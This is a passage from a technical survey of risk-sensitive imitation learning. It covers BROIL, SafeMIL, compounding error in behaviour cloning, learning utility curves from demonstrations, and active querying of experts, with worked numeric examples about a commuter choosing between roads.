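A designer who can't tell whether a demonstrator's caution is a preference or a mistake can choose how cautious the learner should be instead of having it copy the demonstrator's caution. The learner then applies the chosen level of caution to whatever the demonstrations leave uncertain. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car facing a strange object in the road with a vacuuming robot facing a strange pattern on the floor. The demonstrations cover neither case. The car should treat the object as a hazard because a wrong guess could be catastrophic, but a wrong guess by the vacuuming robot is much less risky.

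### Caution about the goal

Their method, BROIL, starts from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The learner has a prior, which gives each candidate cost function a probability, and updates it according to how well each candidate predicts the demonstrator's actions. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Earlier methods usually planned for the average candidate, the most probable one or the worst one. BROIL looks for the policy that minimises

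λ × average cost + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where the average and the CVaR are both over the candidates in the posterior. The designer chooses λ, from 1 for no caution to 0 for planning only for the tail.

Suppose a learner knows that 5% of trips on the fast road end in a crash, but thinks a crash is equally likely to cost 60 or 200. The fast road's average cost is 7.75 if a crash costs 60 and 14.75 if it costs 200. The learner then sees the commuter take the fast road. Under the exponential choice rule with β = 0.5, this choice is about nine times as probable if a crash costs 60 as if it costs 200, so the learner's probability that a crash costs 60 rises to 0.9. The fast road's average cost over the posterior is then 0.9 × 7.75 + 0.1 × 14.75 = 8.45, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 14.75. The safe road costs 10 in both cases. The learner therefore takes the fast road if λ is above about 0.75, and the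 safe road if it is below.

This caution comes only from uncertainty about the cost of a crash. If the learner knew that the cost was 60, it would take the fast road at every λ, even for a commuter who minimises CVaR. Risk-sensitive GAIL matches the demonstrator's attitude to risk, but Brown and colleagues deliberately don't, and they say that this allows policies that may be safer than the demonstrations.

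A second version of BROIL replaces the learner's cost under each candidate with its regret, which here means how much more the learner's behaviour costs than the demonstrator's. This can reverse the result. The safe road costs 2.25 more than the fast road, which the commuter chose, if a crash costs 60, and 4.75 less if a crash costs 200. The first case has a probability of 0.9 and makes up the entire worst tenth, so the learner stays on the fast road at every λ. The regret version protects against doing worse than the demonstrator, which is useful if the demonstrator is good but can preserve a biased demonstrator's mistake.

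BROIL solves either version as a single linear program over occupancy measures, using cost functions sampled from the posterior. Brown and colleagues report that a laptop can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

The first experiment used a prior and no demonstrations. A factory must decide whether to replace the parts of its ageing machines or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but might turn out to be very expensive. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0 and α = 0.01, it always replaces parts at the oldest of four stages and sometimes replaces them at the second and third. Replacing some parts is a hedge because it keeps the factory's average cost moderate whether doing nothing turns out to be cheap or expensive.

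In the second experiment, a demonstrator reached the exit of a grid through white cells only, so the cost of red cells was unclear. At α = 0.05 and λ = 0, the regret version avoided all red cells. The version that minimises cost directly took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also have a high cost and a longer route would cross more of them. Brown and colleagues warn that their policies may not match a person's intuition about what is safe.

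Both versions did better than maximum-entropy IRL, which ignores risk, and LPAL, which plans for the worst candidate. But Brown and colleagues scored the policies against the learner's own posterior, the same one BROIL optimises against. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not that BROIL would do better under a demonstrator's true costs.

### Extending BROIL to unknown environments

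The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of the environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by using reinforcement learning. Its method, PG-BROIL, takes a sample of candidate cost functions with their posterior probabilities and repeats four steps.

1. The learner runs its current policy and records a batch of trajectories.
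2. The program computes the average cost of the batch under every candidate.
3. It finds the VaR of these averages at level α.
4. It adjusts the policy to reduce a weighted sum of the costs. The weight of an ordinary candidate is its probability times λ, and the weight of a candidate in the tail is its probability times λ + (1 − λ)/α.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the fourth step multiplies the commuter's 0.9 probability by 0.5 and the 0.1 probability by 5.5. The learner then plans as if there were a 0.55 chance that a crash costs 200. Scoring each trajectory under many candidates takes extra computation but no extra interaction with the environment.

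Javed and colleagues first tested whether λ controls caution as intended. A simulated robot had to reach a goal and could cut across grey ground of uncertain value. Crossing the ground had an average benefit of 5 but a 5% chance of a loss of 500. With a high λ, the robot went straight across. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the grey ground, and at low values it took a longer path around almost all of the ground.

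They then tested the method on demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. The learner received three pairs of trajectories steered by a person, with the better one in each pair labelled. In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target. None of the five pairs of demonstrations entered a certain region of the table, but in the test this region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

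| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Preference-based RL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which uses the same posterior but plans for the average candidate. In TrashBot, the average candidate gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for collecting rubbish, so the robot had little incentive to collect any. The robot collected more rubbish when it also had to do well under the many other candidates that penalised the white area. Caution improved performance here because the average candidate was wrong. In the arm task,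 both the average and the most probable candidate rewarded the uncertain region, although no demonstration had entered it.

The first three methods had less information because they received only the better trajectory of each pair. RAIL also targets a different risk, that of the highest-cost trajectories under a single cost function. In a third test, on the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the best alternative scored 1.7, but each method had only three training runs.

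### Ground the robot has never seen

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler rule without CVaR. A person drove a simulated ground robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. The program considered 64 candidate reward functions, each giving grass, mud and asphalt a value of −2, −1, 0 or 1. It assigns a terrain the lowest possible value if the posterior for that terrain's value is too spread out, and the posterior average otherwise.

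The baseline, maximum-entropy IRL, learned a negative value for grass but left mud at its starting value of zero, so it ranked mud above grass. In three test scenarios, it spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud. The Bayesian version with a uniform prior spent 21% of its time there in the first scenario and none in the other two.

The rule for uncertain terrain can't explain this improvement. Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, on a scale where 1 means complete uncertainty, and mud scored 0.981. The program therefore used mud's average value, which was negative mainly because more of the allowed values were negative than positive. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have given both mud and grass the lowest value, leaving the robot no reason to prefer grass.

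### Learning a separate cost for danger

The methods described so far treat danger as one part of an uncertain goal. Other methods learn a separate measure of danger and use it to filter or constrain the learner's actions.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts from two sets of recordings. A small set contains "non-preferred" trajectories, which complete the task well but break a safety limit. A larger, unlabelled set mixes safe and unsafe trajectories. Nobody has marked which moments were dangerous, so the program learns from groups, an approach called multiple instance learning.

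The program fills one bag with short segments of non-preferred trajectories and another with segments from the unlabelled set. A neural network gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network so that the non-preferred bag has a higher average total cost. Large bags make this comparison more reliable because the unlabelled bag is more likely to include a safe trajectory. If 5% of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, the chance of including at least one is 34% for a random bag of 8 trajectories and 99.9% for a bag of 128. The learner then clones the unlabelled trajectories, giving much less weight to those with a high learned cost.

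Burnwal and colleagues used 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories in each of six simulated tasks. In the first three, a robot should move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three it moves around hazards. The table gives the average cost in the worst fifth of runs, minus the average cost of a reference policy trained on the true costs.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Best other method | SafeMIL |
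|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 61.1 | 28.9 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer | 222.0 | 180.7 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 128.1 | 99.0 | 5.3 |
| Circle | 227.0 | 28.1 | 106.5 |
| Goal | 49.0 | 49.0 | 40.7 |
| Button | 85.5 | 65.1 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL greatly reduced the tail on the speed tasks while keeping 87% to 99% of the reference policy's reward. Its results on the hazard tasks were mixed. On Goal, its confidence interval overlapped with that of behaviour cloning, and on Button it did no better than behaviour cloning.

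Burnwal and colleagues chose the non-preferred trajectories using the benchmark's true costs. People would have to choose them by judgement or by outcome, and the paper suggests vehicle accidents as a natural source. Suppose the non-preferred set holds 50 trips that ended in a crash, all on the fast road, and the unlabelled set holds trips on both roads. SafeMIL will learn that the fast road is dangerous, and would learn much the same if only one fast-road trip in a thousand ended in a crash, because the non-preferred set doesn't show what share of fast-road trips do. A method that uses accidents this way can overweight rare dangers, as people do. Conversely, if the person choosing the trajectories doesn't recognise some behaviour as dangerous, it will stay in the unlabelled set and the learner will copy it.

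### Learning danger from the distance people keep

In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) use only examples of safe behaviour. They filmed one person carrying objects around other objects on a table, in seven videos of 30 seconds to two minutes. The program measures how far the person kept one object from another, such as a cup from a laptop, and learns g(d), the proportion of safe handling that took place within distance d.

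Seven videos cover few objects, so the prior comes from a vision-language model. ChatGPT rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), which gives each pair a probability p of being safe together. The program multiplies the two sources:

viability = g(d) × p,

and risk falls as viability rises. If p were 0, no distance would be safe enough, so the program moves p closer to 1 as the distance grows. Suppose p is 0.5 and the objects are 30 centimetres apart, which raises p to 0.57. If only 10% of the person's handling was that close, the viability is 0.06. If 80% was, it is 0.46.

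The method therefore judges danger from what a person avoids and from a language model's general knowledge. It multiplies the two values, so a low value from either is enough to make a situation look risky. If the person carelessly holds water over a laptop, the model's low rating can still protect the laptop. But if the person is needlessly afraid of something, a high rating can't offset the effect of that fear, and the robot will keep the same excessive distance. The method also treats every gap as a sign of caution, though a person may keep objects apart because one is bulky or the table has plenty of room.

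Chen and colleagues used the result to set a buffer around each object, then gave the buffers to an ordinary path planner. In 16 robot experiments, 14 people rated how risky each path was. The planner's paths received the best rating 60% of the time, compared with 28% for paths steered by a person and about 6% for each of two learned policies. In another test, the risk estimate matched 17 people's judgments of the most and least risky of five trajectories in both scenes, but two scenes are too few to show much about its reliability.

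These ratings suggest that a robot can look safer than a human operator. They don't show that it has fewer accidents, and the raters may share the demonstrator's fears.

### When conditions differ from the demonstrations

A learner that copies its expert faithfully can also become dangerous if conditions change. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons a learner ends up in unfamiliar states. It may copy the expert imperfectly, or wind and modelling errors may push it off course even if it copies perfectly. They address the first by training the learner to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state. For the second, they add a controller that compares the predicted motion with the actual motion and corrects the difference. Under certain assumptions, this keeps the distribution of real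 states within a known Wasserstein distance, ρ, of the expected one.

*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses ρ during training. The first part of its loss trains the learner to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within distance ρ of the expert's path. Nobody has recorded what the expert would do in those states, so the program extrapolates from the nearest recorded action.

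The second part penalizes danger. At each recorded state, the program predicts the state that the learner's action would lead to and measures how far that state lies beyond the edge of a safe region. It takes the CVaR of that amount under the worst distribution within ρ. If the CVaR is zero or less, there is no penalty and the learner only imitates, but if it is positive, the penalty pushes the learner away from what Aboudonia and Hovakimyan call "blindly imitating the expert".

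When the region has straight edges, the calculation reduces to keeping a margin of

ρ / √(α/n)

from each of its n edges. With two edges, the margin is about 4.5ρ at α = 0.1 and 14ρ at α = 0.01. The square root appears because the worst distribution moves only a fraction of outcomes, and the smaller the fraction, the further each can move.

The test used a simulated drone that learned from ten expert flights around a circle of radius 0.8. The safe region ended at 0.8 to the right and at the top, so the expert's circle touched both edges. With ordinary imitation, the drone followed the circle in calm conditions and drifted off it under disturbances. The correcting controller brought it back closer to the circle, but the drone entered the unsafe area in all three cases. With the new loss, it followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the edges.

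Aboudonia and Hovakimyan show these results only as plots of flight paths, without crash rates or distances. They changed both parts of the loss at once, so the test doesn't show how much the robust matching contributed. They also chose ρ by experiment rather than from the theory, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the drone's margin.

This method depends less on the demonstrator's judgement than the other methods do, because the designer specifies where the danger is. An expert who habitually flies too close to a wall can't teach the drone to do so if the wall is outside the safe region. The method doesn't protect against dangers the designer left out.

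### Caution with a wrong model of the demonstrator

BROIL protects only against candidates with enough probability in its posterior, and a biased demonstrator can make the true candidate's probability very small. Suppose a crash costs the commuter 200, but they believe crashes happen on one trip in 200 instead of one in 20. They expect the fast road to cost about 6, so they take it. A learner that assumes they know the true crash rate treats each such morning as evidence that a crash costs only 60. After two mornings, the true cost has a posterior probability of about 0.013, and the fast road's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 8.6. Even with λ = 0, the learner takes the fast road, whose true average cost is 14.75.

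More caution also can't correct the opposite mistake, when the demonstrator is already too cautious. Suppose a crash costs 60 but the commuter overestimates its probability and takes the safe road. After one morning, the learner assigns a probability of 0.79 to a crash cost of 200 and chooses the safe road at every λ.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the learner draws faulty conclusions. Hong and colleagues list making inference more robust to such departures as a direction for further work. Chan and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes the person is noisy but far-sighted concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

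Caution can help if the posterior includes the bias as a possible explanation. Suppose the learner in the first example gives a prior probability of 0.1 to a commuter for whom a crash costs 200 and who thinks crashes are ten times rarer than they are. It splits the other 0.9 equally between the two well-informed commuters. After the learner sees the commuter take the fast road on two mornings, the total probability that a crash costs 200 is 0.24, and the learner takes the safe road if λ is below about 0.89. BROIL can use any posterior, so this requires no change to the optimisation. But the designer has to supply the 0.1, because the learner can't tell from the choices alone whether the commuter is misinformed.

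### The price of caution

A learner can be too cautious even when its posterior is sound. In Ellis and colleagues' second scenario, the robot that avoided mud travelled 436 units, while the one that drove through it travelled 267. The detour is worthwhile if the mud would trap the robot but not if it is shallow, and the demonstrations contain no evidence either way. Brown and colleagues give the more extreme example of a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

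Planning only for the tail can also make learning less reliable. In the grey-ground task, Javed and colleagues found that λ = 0 produced a policy with worse average performance and worse CVaR than λ = 0.2 did. They suspect that training becomes unstable because a candidate's weight jumps whenever it enters or leaves the tail.

The best value of λ also varies between tasks. Javed and colleagues report results at λ = 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.3 for Boxing and 0.15 for the robot arm. For the first two, they tried several values and reported the best. An imitation learner in the field couldn't choose λ this way without knowing the true costs.

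## What can a fixed set of demonstrations not teach?

Choosing how cautious a learner should be doesn't give it facts that the demonstrations leave out. A passive learner can get some of those facts from more demonstrations of the same kind, but others would still be missing no matter how many the expert gave.

### Dangers too rare to appear

Suppose the expert drives the improved fast road, where 1% of trips end in a crash, and the learner has 100 recorded trips. The chance that none includes a crash is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The learner needs about 300 trips for a 95% chance that at least one includes a crash, and about 3,000 for a danger ten times rarer.

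Measuring the tail of the cost distribution takes more data than observing one tail event. At α = 0.05, the CVaR estimated from 100 trips is the average cost of the five worst trips. The road's true CVaR is 16, but each crash in the sample adds 11 to the estimate.

| Crashes in 100 trips | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5 |
| 1 | 37% | 16 |
| 2 | 18% | 27 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 38 or more |

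The safe road has a loss of 10, so a learner that minimises CVaR would choose the fast road in the first case and the safe road in all the others. A single crash is enough to change its choice. With 10,000 trips, the estimate is typically off by only about 1, so more data fixes this problem as long as the expert keeps driving the fast road.

If the expert always takes the safe road, even a million recordings contain no trips on the fast one. Careful experts also provide fewer examples of recovering from danger. A driver who skids on one trip in 10,000 would need half a million trips to provide 50 examples of getting out of a skid, and a driver who never skids provides none. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that a learner effectively has no way to recover if an error takes it to a state the expert never visits.

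### How small mistakes compound

The learner is likely to need those missing lessons, because it makes mistakes that the expert doesn't. Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and that each mistake leaves the car off course for the rest of the trip, at a cost of 1 per step. A longer trip gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and more time to pay for it. Over H steps, the average cost is roughly

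ε × H² / 2.

With ε = 0.001, the loss is about 5 for a 100-step trip and nearly 20 for a 200-step trip. A learner that could get back on course immediately would lose only 0.1 and 0.2, respectively.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace this quadratic growth to Ross and Bagnell (2010), who showed that it can occur in an environment with only three states.

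Spencer and colleagues describe how a learner's own actions can contribute to such errors. In recordings of drivers stopping at a yellow light, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next. A learner that uses the previous action as an input can therefore predict the driver very well by repeating that action, even on recordings held back from training. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the previous action, so the car keeps braking.

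De Haan and colleagues attributed this failure to the learner confusing causes with correlations. Spencer and colleagues instead attribute it to the learner's mistakes, which take it into situations that are rare in the recordings. They argue that the learner in those experiments could observe everything relevant, so cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a policy flexible enough to represent the expert's.

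Whether more data would help depends on the expert and the learner's policy family. If the family includes the expert's policy, more data can reduce the error to zero. If it doesn't, some error always remains, but the learner can still keep it from growing quadratically if the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to see which states the learner visits, then correcting for how they differ from the states the expert visited. If the expert never visits some states, they consider further questions to the expert unavoidable.

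They also found that plain behaviour cloning does very well on the standard simulated tasks, including those where Ho and Ermon had reported a large advantage for GAIL. Good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle compounding error.

### Why longer tasks don't always need more data

Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic growth is partly a product of how earlier researchers trained and analysed cloned policies. They studied the loss that most engineers already use, the average of −log π(a). If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's average total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

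8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of trajectories, N is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and R is the range of possible total costs. With a million policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the limit is 14% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses whole trajectories. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point is the same whether one follows the expert or the learner. The learner can therefore estimate this probability from the expert's recordings. A trajectory with a disagreement is at most R worse than one without.

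If the learner can lose up to 1 at each step, R equals H and the limit grows linearly with the length of the task, not quadratically. The limit does grow quadratically if the learner needs a separate rule for every step, because N then increases exponentially with H. The learner also needs more data when experts randomise their actions. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's loss, as a share of the possible total, didn't increase with the length of the task.

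These limits apply to the average cost and, as with GAIL, the tail can be much worse. If 1% of the learner's trajectories contain a disagreement, its average cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1% of R, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 could exceed the expert's by up to 20% of R.

The theorem also requires the learner's policy family to contain the expert's policy. A memoryless learner doesn't meet this condition if the expert becomes more careful after a costly start. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case by splitting the learner's error into two parts:

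C × (error of the best policy in the family) + (sampling error).

Error here means a squared distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions. More data removes the sampling error but not the first part. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, as behaviour cloning does, C can grow at least in proportion to H. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a different method can keep C constant, but that method is impractical to compute. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments in which the learner couldn't observe the full state. Cloning got much worse as tasks became longer in these experiments, unlike in Foster and colleagues' tests. A policy family that can't represent the expert may therefore matter more than a shortage of data.

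### When actions are continuous

Other work published in 2025 gave less encouraging results. Foster and colleagues count disagreements with the expert, which works when the learner chooses between a few options, such as two roads. But a learner that chooses a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so nearly every step would count as a disagreement.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small differences in such actions can grow exponentially. They consider stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away, and learners whose policies are smooth and memoryless. In the worst case, the learner's error in use is at least proportional to

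1.05^H × (error on the expert's states),

up to a fixed ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If doubling the data halves the error on the expert's states, the learner needs twice as many demonstrations for every 14 extra steps.

The proof uses two possible environments, each with an expert whose policy keeps that environment stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the recordings which environment it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of a similar system, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

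These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow. The theorem also doesn't apply to some more complex policies. One popular technique is action chunking, in which the learner commits to a short sequence of actions before looking at the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that the commitment isn't essential, because a policy that picks a new action at every step but bases it on an earlier state does about as well.

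If the environment may be unstable, no method of learning from ordinary expert recordings can keep the learner's error from growing exponentially in the worst case, so the recordings themselves have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning works if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough. Zhang and colleagues showed how to spread them by adding small random disturbances while the expert acts, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. On a simulated running robot, this did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert. The method suits a simulator better than a mountain road, where the disturbances could cause an accident.

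When imitation fails, Gao and colleagues similarly advise engineers to look for causes in data coverage, the length of history the policy uses, training choices and changed conditions, rather than blame supervised learning itself.

### One environment is not enough to learn an attitude to risk

Even a perfect record of what an expert does in one environment may not show how the expert would handle different risks. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli study a learner that knows the costs and wants to infer only the attitude to risk. They call this problem utility learning. In terms of costs, they assume that the expert chooses the policy, with memory if necessary, that minimises

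the average of u(total cost),

where u is an increasing utility curve, straight for a risk-neutral expert and, as before, steeper at higher costs for a risk-averse one.

In a deterministic environment, the lowest total cost is best under every increasing curve, so the curve's shape makes no difference. Demonstrations recorded there therefore contain no information about the expert's attitude to risk.

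Random outcomes alone don't reveal how a demonstrator weighs risk. Suppose one commuter squares each total cost before averaging and another cubes it. Both take the safe road when 5% of trips on the fast road end in a crash. If the crash rate falls to 1%, the first commuter's averages are 100 for the safe road and about 61 for the fast one, so they switch. The second commuter's averages are 1,000 and about 2,284, so they stay on the safe road. A learner that only observes trips at the 5% crash rate can't tell which commuter it is watching, however many trips it sees.

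Lazzati and Metelli proved that this can happen even if the learner knows the expert's entire policy. Two curves can fit that policy equally well but share no best policy once the odds or the costs change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost ideal under one fitting curve can be much worse under another.

Each additional environment can rule out some of the remaining curves, as the improved road does for the two commuters. Lazzati and Metelli proved that the learner can identify the curve exactly if it sees all the expert's best policies for every possible combination of odds and costs. Nobody could collect that much data, so the result shows only that varied environments can solve the problem in principle. The proof also assumes that the expert knows the odds, so if the expert has a false belief about crashes, the learner will mistake it for an attitude to risk.

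### Two algorithms and a test with people

Lazzati and Metelli developed two algorithms for learning from several environments. Both need a simulator or another way to sample how each environment responds to actions. The first, CATY-UL, tests whether a proposed curve fits. For each environment, it computes the difference between the average of u, estimated from the expert's trajectories, and the lowest average that any policy could achieve. It accepts the curve if the differences total less than a chosen limit.

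The second, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a curve that fits.

1. The program starts with any increasing curve and computes the best policy for it in each environment, using the running total as memory.
2. It simulates these policies and compares their return distributions with the expert's.
3. It raises the curve at total costs that the computed policies produce more often than the expert does, and lowers it at those the expert produces more often.
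4. It replaces the result with the nearest curve that is increasing and not too steep, then repeats the process. The final answer is the average of all the curves.

The researchers tested their model on data from 15 members of their laboratory. The participants considered a five-step game with four levels. At each step, a player could take a certain payment and stay on the same level, take double the payment with a one in five chance of dropping a level, or take nothing for a one in three chance of moving up. The certain payment was nothing on the lowest level and €500 on the highest. Participants said what they would do at different levels and steps, and with different amounts already won.

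Ten of the 15 participants changed their choice in some situations depending on how much they had already won. This supports the claim that how people handle risk depends on the past, although the sample was small and the questions drew attention to the running total.

Lazzati and Metelli then measured how far each person's choices fell short of the best possible policy under several curves. The average shortfall was 28% under a straight line and 13% under a square-root curve over winnings, which represents risk aversion, so they conclude that the risk-averse curve describes the participants better. But a risk-averse curve also turns the same loss of winnings into a smaller percentage shortfall. For example, a guaranteed prize 28% smaller than the best one is 28% worse on a straight line but only 15% worse after taking square roots, so most of the improvement could appear even if the participants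 had no aversion to risk.

Two participants' choices were within about 1% of the best policy under every curve tested, including one that represents a liking for risk. Playing the same game again would have revealed nothing more about their attitudes to risk.

### Acting when several explanations fit

A learner that can't get more varied demonstrations can still choose how to act when several reward functions fit the ones it has. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods arbitrarily pick one of these reward functions and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action that minimizes the largest possible loss across all the reward functions that fit. Unlike BROIL, this doesn't require assigning probabilities to the reward functions.

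In the earlier example with bounds on how wrong two commuters could be, a crash could cost anywhere from 45 to 125, so the fast road costs between 7 and 11 on average. Always taking the safe road could be up to 3 worse than the best choice, and always taking the fast road up to 1 worse. A learner that takes the fast road three times in four would be at most 0.75 worse on average.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this idea to estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the data, reports the midpoint, and gives half the distance between the two as the largest possible error. In a simulated example with six pieces of feedback, the range was −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reported 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. The largest possible error for an arbitrary choice from the range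 would have been 1.64.

The range includes zero, so the data didn't even settle which policy the simulated person preferred. Estimating the possible error is useful here because the designer can see from it that more feedback is needed. Lazzati and Metelli consider only average returns, so their method would have to be extended to handle an unknown attitude to risk. The guarantee also fails if the true reward isn't among the rewards that fit the data, which can happen when a demonstrator is more biased than the designer assumed.

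### Errors that more data can't average out

Suppose the learner has varied data, a suitable policy family and as many demonstrations as it wants. It will then copy the expert closely, including the expert's mistakes. The amount by which it falls short of what would be best for the expert has two parts:

[cost of the learner − cost of the expert] + [cost of the expert − lowest achievable cost].

More demonstrations shrink the first part. Foster and colleagues' upper bound on it falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and they explicitly don't assume that the expert is optimal. The second part doesn't depend on n. It is 2.25 per morning for the risk-neutral commuter who takes the safe road because they overestimate the chance of a crash.

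In the earlier example of following another car, the best gap is 3 but a shared bias makes drivers aim for 5. Suppose individual drivers' aims also vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and each recording adds a random error of the same size. If the learner averages n recordings from each of m drivers, its expected squared error is

2² + 1²/m + 1²/(m × n).

A hundred recordings of one driver give an error of 5.01, while one recording from each of a hundred drivers gives 4.02. Adding drivers therefore helps more than adding recordings of the same driver, but it doesn't remove the 4 that comes from the bias all the drivers share.

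The usual check, testing the learner on held-out recordings, doesn't detect this error because those recordings contain the same bias. When predicting a new driver's gap, a learner that always keeps a gap of 5 has an expected squared error of 2, compared with 6 for one that always keeps the better gap of 3, so the learner that copies the mistake would score better.

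## When and how should the learner ask the expert for more?

Besides recording more of the same commute, a learner that can question the expert can choose which road the expert drives next, ask about hypothetical roads, or let the expert correct its driving. Each request takes the expert's time, so the learner should prefer requests whose answers could change what it does.

In the earlier example, the learner knew only that a crash costs the risk-neutral commuter between 45 and 125. Which road is better depends on whether that cost is above or below 105. Asking whether a crash would be worse than a certain cost of 85 halves the range, but after a "yes" the learner still won't know which road to take. Asking about 105 instead tells the learner which road to take, whatever the answer.

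### Choosing what the expert faces next

In risk-sensitive IRL, many of the expert's actions make cuts that remove nothing new from the risk envelope. The active version by Chen and colleagues reduces the number of these redundant cuts. It relies on robots often causing the uncertainty that people near them face. For example, a robot car in front of a human driver controls when it brakes.

1. The program computes the cut from the expert's latest action. If the cut shrinks the envelope, the program stores its direction, which depends only on what the action would cost under each outcome.
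2. For each manoeuvre the robot could make, the program samples actions the expert might take next and works out the direction of the cut each would give.
3. It compares these directions with every stored one, counting −1 for an identical direction and 1 for an opposite one. The manoeuvre's score is the sum of these comparisons, averaged over the sampled actions.
4. The robot picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to exp(score).

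In the earlier car-following example, a gap of 4 on an ordinary road showed that the driver puts the chance of braking at no more than 0.4, but the learner needed a toll road to find the lower limit. Suppose the learner can choose the next road. It doesn't know what the driver will do, so it treats every gap from 0 to 10 as equally likely. On the ordinary road, half of these gaps would give another upper limit and half would give a lower limit, so the score is 0. On the toll road, every gap would give a lower limit, so the score is 1. The learner therefore picks the toll road with probability 0.73.

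Chen and colleagues tested the method on six randomly generated systems, each with a simulated expert, ten state variables and three possible outcomes. They ran the active and passive versions 30 times on each system, for 100 steps each time. The passive version learned quickly in some runs but got stuck on redundant demonstrations in others. The active version's prediction errors fell faster and varied less between runs. In one active run, the eighth demonstration removed a region that a passive run had not explored after 47 demonstrations. They reported learning curves but did not say how many demonstrations the method saved.

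The evidence from people is much weaker. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that kept its speed, accelerated or braked, with a new selection every four seconds. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two versions, because people tend to change their driving style between runs. They looked back at the moment that had most narrowed one participant's envelope. The active method would have favoured acceleration then, with a probability of 0.42, but the car's fixed schedule already gave it a probability of about 0.4, so the active method would hardly have made acceleration more likely.

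The method also assumes the expert's envelope stays fixed, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust to what they see. A robot that brakes often to study a driver's reactions may teach the driver to expect braking, and so change the attitude it is trying to measure.

### Choosing environments that reveal the goal

A similar method helps the learner infer the expert's goal rather than their attitude to risk. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment for each expert demonstration. This is practical when the environment is easy to change, as in a driving simulator, and the expert's time is limited.

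Some environments reveal far more than others. Suppose the commuter wants a low average cost but chooses noisily, following the exponential choice rule with β = 1, and a crash costs them 60. The information that one choice gives about the cost of a crash is then

p² × q × (1 − q),

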